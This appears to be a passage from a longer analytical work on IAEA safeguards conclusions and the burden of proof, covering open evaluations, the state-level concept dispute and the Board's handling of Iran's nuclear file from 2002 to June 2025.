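The 62 states whose evaluations were open for 2019 included Haiti, Lesotho, Mexico and the Marshall Islands as well as Iran and Iraq. An open evaluation is therefore very weak evidence that a state is hiding something. Some evaluations stay open because a government has little capacity for the paperwork. In 2019, the IAEA started helping 19 states that had not yet submitted their initial inventory or their first declarations under an Additional Protocol.

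An evaluation can stay open for years. Morocco's Additional Protocol came into force in April 2011, but it first received the broader conclusion for 2024. The United Arab Emirates has had a protocol since December 2010, and its evaluation was still open in the yearly statement for 2019. The statement does not give the reason an evaluation is still open, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is slow paperwork or a concern about the state's nuclear activities.

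The IAEA cannot introduce "integrated safeguards", with less intensive inspection of declared facilities, until it has drawn the broader conclusion for a state. A state that diverts uranium or spent fuel still needs plants to turn it into weapons material. If the IAEA is confident that no secret plants exist, it has less reason to check the declared material so closely.

The reduction is not automatic. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 69 states for 2019 but applied integrated safeguards in only 67 of them, leaving out Jordan and Turkey. It also matters little to a country with no reactors or enrichment plants. By the end of 2019 the IAEA had prepared individual inspection approaches for 37 states with open evaluations, and 25 of those states had a small quantities protocol. For such countries, the broader conclusion mainly offers reputation. Rasheed's *What does the IAEA's latest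 nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* shows that governments do value that. It presents the Emirates' fourth year with the broader conclusion as the IAEA's "highest" safeguards assurance.

An open evaluation normally brings no accusation, and neither do some refusals of access. According to *IAEA Nuclear Oversight Grew in 2019* (Davenport, 2020), the IAEA recorded in its yearly report for 2019 that three states had kept inspectors out of certain areas within declared facilities, and that it had resolved only one of these cases. Five states had not given timely access. The IAEA named none of these states and concluded that such difficulties had produced no indication of proliferation concern. Goldschmidt thought officials would not risk burying serious problems in the yearly report. These cases do not refute him, because the Secretariat may have been right to consider them minor, but outsiders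 cannot check this without knowing which states were involved.

### Losing it without being accused

In the summary of the 2019 report, the IAEA wrote that it could not draw the broader conclusion for one state that had received it before. Davenport identified the state as Libya. The IAEA could not verify the actual status of nuclear material that Libya had previously declared at one location. Davenport thought the likely reason was the country's poor security, which made routine inspection difficult.

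Libya moved to the list of states with open evaluations. The result seems odd, because inspectors could not check material that Libya had declared, but the IAEA kept Libya, with a footnote, among the states whose declared material it concluded was in peaceful use. The IAEA did not present the unchecked material as diverted.

A later episode in Libya shows why that restraint can be right. In March 2023, the IAEA told its members that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium concentrate had gone missing from a site outside the government's control. Most of it then turned up at the same site, according to Mining Weekly's *IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for*. It is unclear whether this was the site that inspectors could not check in 2019. Natural concentrate must be converted and enriched before it can be used in a weapon, so the IAEA had time to wait for an answer.

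Ukraine more clearly lost the assurance through no fault of its own. It received the broader conclusion for 2019, but for 2025 the IAEA was again unable to draw it because, as the European Union put it, "conditions outside Ukrainian control" prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The IAEA found no indication of proliferation concern in Ukraine. In the same statement, the European Union blamed Iran's lack of cooperation for the IAEA's inability to verify the country's declared highly enriched uranium, and called that inability a matter of proliferation concern. It separately noted "with grave concern" that the IAEA had drawn no conclusion for 2025 about declared material at several Iranian facilities.

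Ukraine lost the broader conclusion even though the missing access was not its fault. This is reasonable because the conclusion is meant to show other governments how much the inspectors know, and Ukraine's lack of fault does not help inspectors know more about material behind a front line. Fault matters when someone wants to treat the missing access as a breach or as evidence against the state.

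The state bears the burden of persuasion for the broader conclusion, because an open question is enough for inspectors to withhold it, though they need more than that to accuse the state. A state may therefore go years with neither the conclusion nor an accusation, which does limited harm as long as it loses only an assurance and some convenience.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

The IAEA uses the term "state-level concept" for planning and evaluating safeguards for a country as a whole. It first used the term in its report for 2004. In 2012, several governments complained that nobody had clearly described the concept to them. They were especially uneasy about the use of state-specific factors to shape inspections and the use of information from outside sources, including other governments. Some feared that these would lead to biased and politically motivated conclusions.

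The fear had some basis in how the process works. Since the IAEA must address every inconsistency before it draws the broader conclusion, a hostile government could in principle delay a rival's conclusion by repeatedly supplying allegations, without having to prove any of them. North Korea had complained about third-party information in 1992, but that dispute was about access to particular buildings. Under the state-level concept, such information can affect the assessment of any country.

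The Director General responded with a description in August 2013 and a much longer one a year later. In the longer one, the IAEA listed six factors that it takes into account:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn
- the state's nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the technical ability of the authority that keeps its nuclear accounts
- the way particular safeguards measures work in that state
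- the nature and scope of its cooperation
- the IAEA's own experience there

It added that its analysis concerned nuclear material and involved no judgement about whether a state intended to seek weapons. In 2015, the IAEA's General Conference, which includes all its member states, passed a resolution calling for state-level safeguards to keep strictly to existing agreements and for the IAEA to consult each state about the approach used for that state.

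Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, replies to the critics in a paper with Hibbs, Kuchinov and Tuzov. They argue that the concept was a new name for something the IAEA had been doing since the mid-1990s, and that the agency had described it to the General Conference every year from 2005. They add that it did not enlarge the IAEA's authority, because the earlier concentration on declared facilities was "a matter of practice and not a matter of law".

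This is a good answer to the charge that the IAEA had given itself new powers. It is less convincing on bias, since a practice can be old, lawful and still biased. The paper partly concedes this, noting that the IAEA's descriptions do not explain in detail how the evaluation groups avoid errors and bias. It recommends that the IAEA publish more about how it corroborates information from third parties, and it rejects secrecy as an excuse because these internal procedures are not particularly sensitive.

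Two of the listed factors, last year's conclusion and the state's record of cooperation, help determine how closely inspectors look this year. A state with an open evaluation can therefore expect closer inspection, which may turn up new inconsistencies that keep the evaluation open. Better procedures would not remove this problem. Closer inspection is sensible if the state is hiding something. An honest state with poor records must spend time and effort on the extra visits, but they also give it more chances to settle the IAEA's questions.

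## Iran 2002–2015: past breaches, missing confidence and a file closed by vote

An open evaluation usually does a state little harm, but the questions about Iran reached the UN Security Council. They began in August 2002, when an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. In February 2003, Iran acknowledged two uranium enrichment plants at Natanz. Building them did not in itself break the rules that then applied to Iran, which required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Inspectors found the breaches when they asked how Iran could have designed such plants without testing anything.

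### What Iran had hidden

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, reported the answers on 10 November 2003 in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Most of the reports and resolutions on Iran share this title, so readers can distinguish them only by date. Iran's account had changed several times as laboratory results came in.

In 1991, Iran imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, without reporting it. When inspectors found 1.9 kg missing from two small cylinders, Iran blamed leaking valves. In October 2003, it admitted using the missing gas to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Earlier that year, Iran had denied inspectors access to the workshop, refused to let them take samples, and renovated part of it to prevent detection, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of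 the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). Samples taken there in August 2003 still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared.

In 1998, Iran told the IAEA that it had lost some uranium during processing, which is an ordinary reason for a shortfall in a plant's accounts. In July 2003, inspectors found laboratory waste containing a uranium compound that Iran said it had never made. Iran then admitted that it had made the compound from the uranium it had reported as lost.

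The November 2003 report lists many such failures. Iran had not reported its centrifuge tests, its imports of uranium metal for laser enrichment, a range of conversion experiments, or the separation of a small amount of plutonium. It had not supplied design information for the places where it did this work. It had also failed on many occasions to cooperate, "through concealment". Iran said it had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12.

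The quantities were mostly small. The IAEA later estimated the separated plutonium at about 100 milligrams, one eighty-thousandth of the 8 kg it treats as enough for a bomb. But the work covered enrichment and reprocessing, which the IAEA called the most sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. Iran had admitted most of these breaches, and samples supported several of the admissions, so the IAEA did not have to infer the breaches from missing access.

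### No evidence or no proof

In the same report, ElBaradei wrote that there was "no evidence" to date that the previously undeclared material and activities were related to a weapons programme. In the next sentence, he wrote that, given Iran's past concealment, it would take some time before the IAEA could conclude that the programme was exclusively peaceful. The "no evidence" finding covered only activities that inspectors already knew about, and ElBaradei explicitly withheld any assurance about the rest of the country.

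Some commentators put the burden of proof on Iran. The Carnegie Endowment (2003), an American think tank, wrote that Iran could face sanctions if the Board found that it had "failed to conclusively prove it has no nuclear arms program". Neither the safeguards agreement nor ElBaradei's report contained such a standard. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities*, ElBaradei told the Board only that the IAEA needed more time before it could conclude that Iran had declared everything and that its programme was exclusively peaceful.

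The United States objected from the other side. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the US envoy, Kenneth Brill, told the Board the sentence was "questionable" and should have referred to a lack of "proof". ElBaradei dismissed this as "disingenuous".

Brill was right about the word "evidence", which covers anything that makes a claim more likely. Concealment counts because a government that wants a bomb has more reason to hide enrichment than one that wants only reactor fuel. ElBaradei himself treated the concealment as a reason to withhold a conclusion. In a statement that the IAEA (2005) circulated, Iran claimed it had kept quiet about lawful work to avoid further illegal restrictions on its rights. That motive could explain some of the secrecy, so the concealment is weaker evidence of a weapons programme, but it is still evidence.

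But Brill claimed more than the IAEA had established when he said that the purpose of the deception was "the pursuit of nuclear weapons", according to the Southeast Missourian's *US envoy criticizes UN agency report as too soft on Iran*. His argument that the deception was itself non-compliance was stronger, because it would have held even if all the uranium had been meant for power reactors.

The Board made no finding of non-compliance in 2003. In September, it decided that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to remedy its failures, using the wording that paragraph 18 of the model agreement provides for urgent demands. By 26 November, Iran had promised full disclosure, suspended enrichment and agreed to sign an Additional Protocol, and European governments wanted milder language than Washington did. In the resolution it adopted that day, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards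 Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the Board recalled its September decision and deplored Iran's concealment.

Both sides said the resolution supported their position. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said it had proved Iran's "transparency and truthfulness", while Brill said the Board had acknowledged Iran's past behaviour "as non-compliance", according to PBS (2003). The Board had accepted that the breaches took place but put off deciding what they amounted to in law, so neither description was accurate.

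### The split result of November 2004

A year later, the IAEA reported that "all the declared nuclear material in Iran has been accounted for," and that therefore none of it had gone to prohibited activities. But the agency was "not yet in a position to conclude" that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. The IAEA Board repeated both statements in a resolution that month.

The declared inventory now included material that Iran had hidden until 2003, so a clean count showed only that Iran was correctly reporting the material it had admitted to or inspectors had found.

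Inspectors still had two main questions about enrichment. One was where the enriched particles had come from. Iran said they came from contaminated imported centrifuge parts, and the IAEA wrote that its samples tended, "on balance", to support a foreign origin for much of the contamination. The other was how far Iran had got with centrifuges. Iran said it had received drawings of an advanced design in the mid-1990s and done nothing with them until 2002. The IAEA did not think Iran's reasons for this gap were enough to rule out secret work in the meantime. It was also still examining a bottled plutonium solution that seemed younger than Iran claimed.

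Some doubts would have remained no matter how well Iran cooperated. Its early conversion experiments had ended more than a decade earlier, and it lacked records of how much uranium had gone into the waste. The IAEA accepted that it could no longer account precisely for the material. Its inspectors instead examined the old equipment, which looked little used, and considered this consistent with the small scale Iran had declared.

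In June 2004, the Board heard allegations of nuclear-related work at Lavisan-Shian, a former defence ministry site in Tehran, and of a possible attempt to hide it by removing every building after November 2003. Iran said it had to return the land to the city after a dispute, and it supplied documents. Inspectors found no nuclear material in the soil and vegetation, but they warned that the demolition would have made any traces very hard to detect. They could not verify what had happened there. How much that uncertainty should count against Iran depends on whether it cleared the land for the city or because of the inspectors.

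The IAEA also acknowledged that its authority to investigate possible weapons work "is limited" without some link to nuclear material, because safeguards agreements and Additional Protocols are about such material. Iran had allowed the visit to Lavisan-Shian voluntarily. An assurance that the whole programme was peaceful might therefore depend on evidence that inspectors had no clear right to demand.

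Because of Iran's past concealment, the IAEA still expected a conclusion on undeclared activities to take longer than in a normal case. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors* described the problem as a "confidence deficit" and said that Iran needed to restore confidence through active cooperation and full transparency, but it did not say how anyone would know when Iran had done enough.

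### What the Board found in September 2005

Iran suspended its enrichment-related work again in November 2004 while it negotiated with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. In August 2005, it resumed converting uranium at Esfahan and did not stop when the Board asked it to. On 24 September, the Board adopted the IAEA resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Only Venezuela voted against it. China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa were among those that abstained, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005).

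The resolution contains two findings. In paragraph 1, the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches", as detailed in the November 2003 report, constituted non-compliance under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. This finding rests on proven breaches that the Board had known about for almost two years. It does not depend on what Iran might still be hiding or why it had hidden anything.

Iran had also corrected much of its non-compliance by filing the missing accounting reports, supplying design information and presenting its declared material to inspectors. The Board noted "good progress" in the same resolution. The wording of the Statute supports the Board, though one could object that a rule meant to make states remedy their breaches serves little purpose once they have done so. The Statute covers non-compliance that the Board finds "to have occurred", which includes breaches that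 have since been corrected.

Paragraph 2 rests partly on doubt. The Board found that Iran's programme raised questions within the competence of the Security Council, which is the test in Article III.B.4. The Board cited the history of concealment, the nature of the activities, the issues that verification had brought to light, and "the resulting absence of confidence" that the programme was exclusively peaceful. The concealment was on record, but the absence of confidence was a judgement about what the Board's governments were prepared to believe, and no inspection could show that judgement to be true or false.

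The word "resulting" limits this ground somewhat, because it ties the Board's lack of confidence to what Iran had done. The paragraph would therefore not fit a country like Ukraine, where inspectors lost access through no fault of the government. The Board also did not claim to know the programme's purpose, and described itself in the preamble as "Uncertain of Iran's motives".

The Board therefore found non-compliance under one article, based on proven breaches, and used the remaining doubt only to notify the Council under another, which requires no finding of a breach. In 1993 it had declared the IAEA unable to verify non-diversion in North Korea. It did not do the same for Iran, although it might have tried, since that clause also covers undeclared material. In North Korea, inspectors had measurements that suggested plutonium was missing, whereas in Iran they had accounted for all the declared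 material and had no comparable quantity to look for.

The law does not explain why the Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 rather than in November 2003, because the breaches it relied on were the same. The Board acted after Iran had become less willing to suspend its work and had resumed activities that its safeguards agreement allowed. In the IAEA's *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statement on Iran* (2005), ElBaradei described the vote as a message that the international community was dissatisfied with Iran's current cooperation and confidence-building. Security Council Report's *GOV/2005/77* (2005), a summary by an organisation that follows the Council's work, wrongly describes the non-compliance as Iran's refusal to suspend enrichment and ratify the Additional Protocol. The mistake is understandable given the timing, but paragraph 1 of the resolution cites only the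 breaches in the 2003 report.

### Requests beyond the agreement

In paragraph 4 of the resolution, the Board urged Iran to adopt transparency measures that "extend beyond the formal requirements of the Safeguards Agreement and Additional Protocol". These included giving inspectors access to individuals, procurement documents, equipment with both civilian and military uses, and some military-owned workshops. The Board also asked Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing again, ratify the Additional Protocol, and reconsider building a heavy-water reactor.

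These requests served different purposes. Interviews and purchase records could have settled open questions, such as what Iran did with the centrifuge drawings. In effect, the Board was enlarging Iran's burden of production to include evidence the Board could not demand. Suspending enrichment would have given inspectors almost no information about the past, but it would have limited what Iran could do while they were still in doubt. The doubt would therefore have counted against Iran even if it had nothing more to hide. The Board openly called the suspension "voluntary" and "non legally binding".

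Four days later, the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) called the demands "extralegal" and the allegation of non-compliance political and without legal foundation. It warned that, if the Board insisted on the resolution, Iran would end its voluntary measures, including its application of the Additional Protocol.

The Board had left open when it would report to the Council. The United States said in its *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) that Board members had held back in September and again in November to give Iran another chance at diplomacy. In January 2006, Iran removed IAEA seals at Natanz and resumed enrichment research. On 4 February, the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, according to the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2006).

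China and Russia, which could each veto any Council action, had gone from abstaining to voting in favour. The United States and the Europeans had wanted to persuade both to support a report to the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*.

The Board asked ElBaradei to send the Council all the IAEA's reports and resolutions on Iran's safeguards, according to his letter, which UN Secretary-General Annan (2006) passed on. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, as it had warned it would, so inspectors lost some of the access they needed to settle the remaining doubts. In July 2006 the Council made the suspension of enrichment compulsory, and in December it imposed sanctions. Iran was now legally bound to carry out a suspension that the Board had called voluntary ten months earlier.

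### Asking Iran to prove a negative

A logical objection underlies Iran's legal complaint. No government can prove that it has no secret programme anywhere on its territory, so if the Council keeps up the pressure until confidence returns, an honest government might never escape it.

Iran's own versions of the argument were weaker. Its foreign ministry claimed the Director General had admitted that Iran had not diverted anything, but he had said this only of declared material. In a letter that the United Nations (2008) circulated, Iran argued that the Board could not refer a state to the Council until inspectors had determined "non-compliance (diversion towards military purposes)". The Statute does not equate non-compliance with military diversion. Iran added that the IAEA had never reported any non-compliance, but in November 2003 ElBaradei had written of Iran's "breaches of its obligation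 to comply".

The better reply to Iran is that its concealment had lost it the benefit of the doubt. The concealment raised doubts about Iran's honesty and also about how well inspections work. The IAEA had missed 18 years of centrifuge development, so finding nothing in Iran was weaker evidence than it had seemed. In the invented example of the hidden plant, a clean search cut the observer's estimate of the chance that the plant existed from one in ten to about one in fifty. If the disclosures led him to start at three in ten and to expect inspectors to find only two in five such plants, instead of four in five, the same search would leave his estimate at about one in five.

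That justifies a longer and wider search, but not an endless one, and the IAEA did find ways to close individual questions. Under a work plan agreed in 2007, it examined Iran's past experiments with polonium-210, which can help start the chain reaction in a bomb but also has civilian uses. It then declared the question "no longer outstanding at this stage". Acton (2008), a physicist who works on nuclear policy, pointed out that the IAEA had reached no view on Iran's motives and had only obtained a consistent picture of what Iran did. Iran could meet that standard by producing evidence, but nobody could say what would prove its intentions.

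Iran sometimes accepted the burden of proof it called unlawful. In June 2012, it told the Board that it had taken steps beyond its obligations "to prove to the international community" that the allegations were baseless, according to the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2012).

### Closing the file in 2015

By then the dispute had moved to what the IAEA called possible military dimensions. In November 2011, the agency published detailed information suggesting that Iran had worked on designing a nuclear weapon. The standard wording of its reports had also hardened. In 2004, it was "not yet" able to conclude that Iran had no undeclared material. By 2013, it was "unable to provide credible assurance" of this because Iran was not cooperating, as quoted in *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (Arms Control Law, 2013).

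In July 2015, Iran reached a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. On the same day, it agreed a road map with the IAEA for answering the remaining questions by a fixed date. Before they had seen the answers, the six governments promised in the deal to submit a resolution to the Board "with a view to closing the issue".

Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, issued the final assessment on 2 December. The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and some activities after that. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material in connection with it. These findings lend some support to Brill's doubts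 about the phrase "no evidence", although ElBaradei had written only about what inspectors knew in November 2003.

Inspectors could not establish some points, including what a building at Parchin, a military site, had been used for. The IAEA had information about a chamber there for explosives tests, while Iran said the building had stored chemicals. The evidence did not support Iran's account, and the IAEA wrote that Iran's extensive alterations to the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" verification. The case for an adverse inference was stronger here than at Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had altered Parchin after inspectors asked to see it.

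On 15 December, the Board nevertheless closed its consideration of the matter by consensus. It found that Iran had completed the activities in the road map on schedule, but did not find that Iran's explanations were true. In burden-of-proof terms, Iran had met a burden of production, and the Board no longer made it bear the risk of the remaining questions.

There was a reasonable case for closing the file. The deal gave inspectors wider access to Iran's current programme, which mattered more to other countries' security than a full history of work that had apparently ended by 2009. But Iran faced no further consequence from the Board for altering the Parchin site or for giving an explanation of it that the evidence did not support. A government in a similar position could conclude that it need not answer every question if the other side wants an agreement badly enough.

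The closure did not bring Iran the broader conclusion, even after it began applying the Additional Protocol again in January 2016.

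## Iran 2018–2025: failure to explain treated as a breach

In February 2019, while Iran was applying the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors took samples at an undeclared warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Israel had announced five months earlier that the site held nuclear-related material and equipment. By then Iran had emptied it, according to FDD (2019), an American think tank.

The samples contained uranium particles that Iran has never explained to the IAEA's satisfaction. In June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with the investigation that followed, but it did not find that Iran had diverted anything.

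### How a particle becomes a question

The IAEA called the particles "anthropogenic", meaning that someone had processed the uranium. They matter because Iran had declared no nuclear material at Turquzabad, even though they are far too small to use in a weapon. Either undeclared material or contaminated equipment had been there, or someone had brought the particles in from outside. A laboratory can identify the uranium but often cannot tell which of these happened. The state is better placed to find out, because it can check its own records and question the people who used the site.

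The IAEA therefore asks the state for an explanation. Article 69 of Iran's safeguards agreement obliges Iran to clarify its reports on request. Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to let a state clear up an inconsistency before drawing conclusions about it. The IAEA cited both articles when it sent Iran questions in 2019, according to its May 2022 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*.

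Iran denies that either article obliged it to give access. It could also argue that Article 69 concerns reports, and that it had filed none about a warehouse. But the particles raised doubts about whether the reports it had filed were complete, and Article 3 adds a general duty to cooperate.

The IAEA wanted "technically credible" answers from Iran. Its reports don't define the phrase, but they show that inspectors looked for a source that could have left the kind of uranium found at a site, and checked Iran's account against satellite images and other records.

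### Four locations

Iran told the IAEA in January 2019 that there had been no undeclared material or activity at Turquzabad. Satellite images had shown scraping and landscaping there since early November 2018. The first particles inspectors found were natural uranium, and their composition suggested uranium conversion, the chemical processing that comes before enrichment. The IAEA rejected Iran's explanation in November 2020 as not technically credible.

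Further analysis found slightly depleted uranium and low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. The IAEA noted that these particles resembled others found in Iran years earlier, which had come from imported centrifuge parts. The resemblance suggested a possible source, but Iran had not yet explained the new particles.

Inspectors could have settled more by examining the shipping containers that had stood at the site. The Institute for Science and International Security (2019), a think tank in Washington, reported that Iran had refused them access to the contaminated items it had removed. The IAEA assessed that some containers had left the site intact in 2018 for an unknown location. In August 2023, Iran said that it had dismantled all the containers on site and promised information on where the parts had gone. By February 2025, it had still not supplied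 any, according to that month's IAEA report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

In August 2019, the IAEA sent Iran questions about two sites, Varamin and Marivan, along with photographs and other documents. Iran did not answer. The IAEA asked for access in January 2020, and Iran refused. The IAEA's Board called on Iran to cooperate in June, and Iran let inspectors in after agreeing a joint statement with the agency in August. They found anthropogenic (human-processed) uranium at both sites.

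Iran said in March 2022 that Varamin had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The IAEA answered that neither its samples nor satellite images supported this, and that making salt would not explain the uranium. It assessed that Varamin had been an undeclared pilot plant from 1999 to 2003, which turned ore into uranium oxide and "possibly" into the compounds needed for enrichment. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (August 2024) omits the word "possibly", although its footnote cites only the 2022 report. The IAEA may have had new grounds for the stronger claim, but the 2024 report does not give them.

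Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, was an explosives test area with a group of support buildings nearby. The IAEA had information that Iran may have planned to use nuclear material there in 2003. In July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told Iran about the Turquzabad results, satellite images began to show the support buildings being demolished. After the inspectors' visit, the bunkers at the test area disappeared too. Iran said that a private buyer had demolished the buildings for scrap metal, and that looters had stripped the bunkers before Iran tore them down.

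Iran explained the site by saying that an organisation from another country had managed a mine there until 1994, and that the support area then stood empty. Satellite images contradicted the claim that nothing had happened there between 1994 and 2018. The IAEA also asked the other country, which replied that Iran's information showed no link between the organisation's work and the particles. Iran then suggested that someone had contaminated the site as sabotage. It also called the IAEA's photographs of the bunkers "fabricated", although they matched what the inspectors had seen on their visit.

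### Two files that closed

In 2023, Iran again pointed to the mine, now suggesting that depleted uranium particles at Marivan could have come from "laboratory instruments and equipment" used by the miners, as quoted in The National (2023), an Emirati newspaper. The IAEA called this "a possible explanation" and declared the matter no longer outstanding. The *U.S. Statement* (2023) objected that Iran had given no evidence for the explanation.

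The objection was fair, but the explanation was plausible, since depleted uranium has ordinary uses such as shielding in industrial equipment. The decision weakens the complaint that Iran faced an impossible standard, because the IAEA stopped asking about the particles once it had a plausible account, even without proof. The IAEA still considered the evidence from Marivan consistent with Iran having run explosive experiments there in preparation for using neutron detectors.

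The IAEA had closed its questions about Lavisan-Shian in January 2022, although Iran had not answered them. Iran had levelled this former defence ministry site in 2003 and 2004. In 2019, the IAEA had indications that someone in Iran had drilled into a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003 and chemically processed the flakes. It asked Iran about this and received no reply. It later identified the place as Lavisan-Shian. Another visit there would have been pointless, so inspectors looked for the disc at a declared laboratory that had made similar ones. They could not find it, but it might have been melted down and recast.

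The IAEA later explained that further effort was unlikely to help because Iran had provided so little information, the site was gone, and so much time had passed. Iran therefore avoided further inquiry partly by saying little and demolishing the site. The IAEA limited that advantage by maintaining its assessment that Iran should have declared the metal and the work done on it.

### The missing uranium metal

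The declared laboratory was the Jaber Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Laboratory, where Iran had made uranium metal in experiments between 1995 and 2000. In 2003–2004, Iran declared the material left over from this work. It later sent metal and solid waste to its conversion plant at Esfahan and dissolved them, which allowed inspectors to measure the uranium in the waste accurately for the first time. In March 2022, they checked the dissolution of what Iran had declared as 302.7 kg of natural uranium, and their result did not match that amount.

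In February 2024, Iran filed corrected accounts showing less uranium in the waste than it had originally declared. The IAEA considered the discrepancy at Esfahan settled, but the correction created another gap at the laboratory, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024) also noted. Suppose a laboratory starts with 100 kg of uranium and records 60 kg as metal and 40 kg as waste. If the waste turns out to contain only 35 kg, correcting that entry fixes the waste account but leaves 5 kg with no recorded destination.

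The IAEA told Iran in May 2024 that measurement error could not explain the gap. Iran replied in July that the metal had been under IAEA seal and that nobody had done anything to it. A seal can show that nobody has opened a container since inspectors closed it, but not how much uranium went in. The IAEA answered that the old figures had been approximate. In August, it said the missing amount was larger than it had first thought.

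On 2 October, Iran said that the IAEA's evaluation was "not correct" and that its accounts for Esfahan "must be revised". In effect, Iran was withdrawing the correction it had filed eight months earlier. The IAEA declined to reopen the Esfahan figures, which agreed with its own measurements, and Iran rejected the evaluation again in November.

The IAEA's measurements of the waste are better evidence than an estimate from two decades earlier. But neither its August 2024 report nor its February 2025 report gives the missing amount or the uncertainty of the calculation, so outsiders cannot work out how often measurement error alone would produce such a gap. They could do so for the two invented plants because the errors, 2 kg and 8 kg, were given.

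### What the IAEA concluded in May 2025

In November 2024, the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment of Iran's "past and present outstanding issues", according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The IAEA delivered it on 31 May 2025. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the assessment's main conclusion that three locations, and possibly others, "were part of an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s.

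Official and expert accounts differ on which three sites. Grossi's *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* named Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, where inspectors had found particles. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) listed Lavisan-Shian instead of Turquzabad. That list fits the dates better, because Iran used Turquzabad as a store from 2009. The Board named Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad as the places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. It probably left out Marivan because the IAEA had assessed only that Iran planned to use nuclear material there.

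| Subject | What the IAEA concluded | What it could not determine |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared uranium | Iran used some in the old programme | Whether it had been used up, mixed with declared material, or was still outside safeguards |
| Turquzabad | Iran kept nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both there from 2009 to 2018 | Where the items went |
| Marivan | Iran ran explosive tests there and planned one with nuclear material | Whether the planned test took place |
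| Varamin | Iran ran a pilot conversion plant there | Whether it built the larger plant it had planned |
| Current programme | No credible indications of an undeclared structured programme | Whether Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful |

The assessment also included new claims about weapons work. According to Albright and colleagues, the IAEA judged that Iran had used uranium at Lavisan-Shian to make small neutron sources, which help start the chain reaction in a bomb, and had tested them with explosives. It also judged that four of the Marivan tests had used full-scale, hemispherical versions of the explosive system that compresses a bomb's core.

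The metal in the neutron sources came from a batch of about 10 kg made at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory, and this connected Lavisan-Shian to the missing uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, so 10 kg contains roughly 70 g of uranium-235, compared with 25 kg in a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. The missing metal matters mainly as evidence of what Iran did with it and of how complete Iran's declarations are.

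Albright and colleagues also reported that the IAEA had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. If so, Iran's answers deserve less weight, because Iran could have prepared them to fit what the IAEA already knew.

The finding about the current programme favours Iran. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* added that American intelligence agencies supported the finding. But the finding is weaker evidence than it would have been while Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol.

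### The resolution of 12 June 2025

The Board adopted its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. In paragraph 3, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for its "many failures" since 2019 to provide "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material and activities.

In 2005, the Board had also written of "many failures", but those included hidden imports and experiments, most of which Iran had admitted. This time the breach was Iran's conduct during the investigation. The Board could have based the breach on the Director General's conclusion that Iran failed to declare material at three locations, but it put that conclusion in the preamble instead. Iran denied having any undeclared material, but the Board could establish that Iran had left letters unanswered without settling that dispute.

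In the taxi fare example, an employee who fails to hand in her receipt may lose the money. Paragraph 3 goes further and treats Iran's failure to explain as a breach in itself. This puts a heavier burden of production on Iran, but Iran already had a duty to cooperate under its agreement. In November 2022, the Board had also decided that it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to explain the particles, say where the material or equipment was, and give the IAEA the information and access it needed. The Board repeated this decision in June and November 2024. Carlson would count failing to meet such a demand as a refusal to cooperate, whether or not Iran was hiding anything.

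The legal case is less clear-cut for the access Iran refused in January 2020, because the IAEA had requested it under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying only provisionally, while paragraph 3 concerns the safeguards agreement. The case is stronger for the unanswered questions and the unmet demands.

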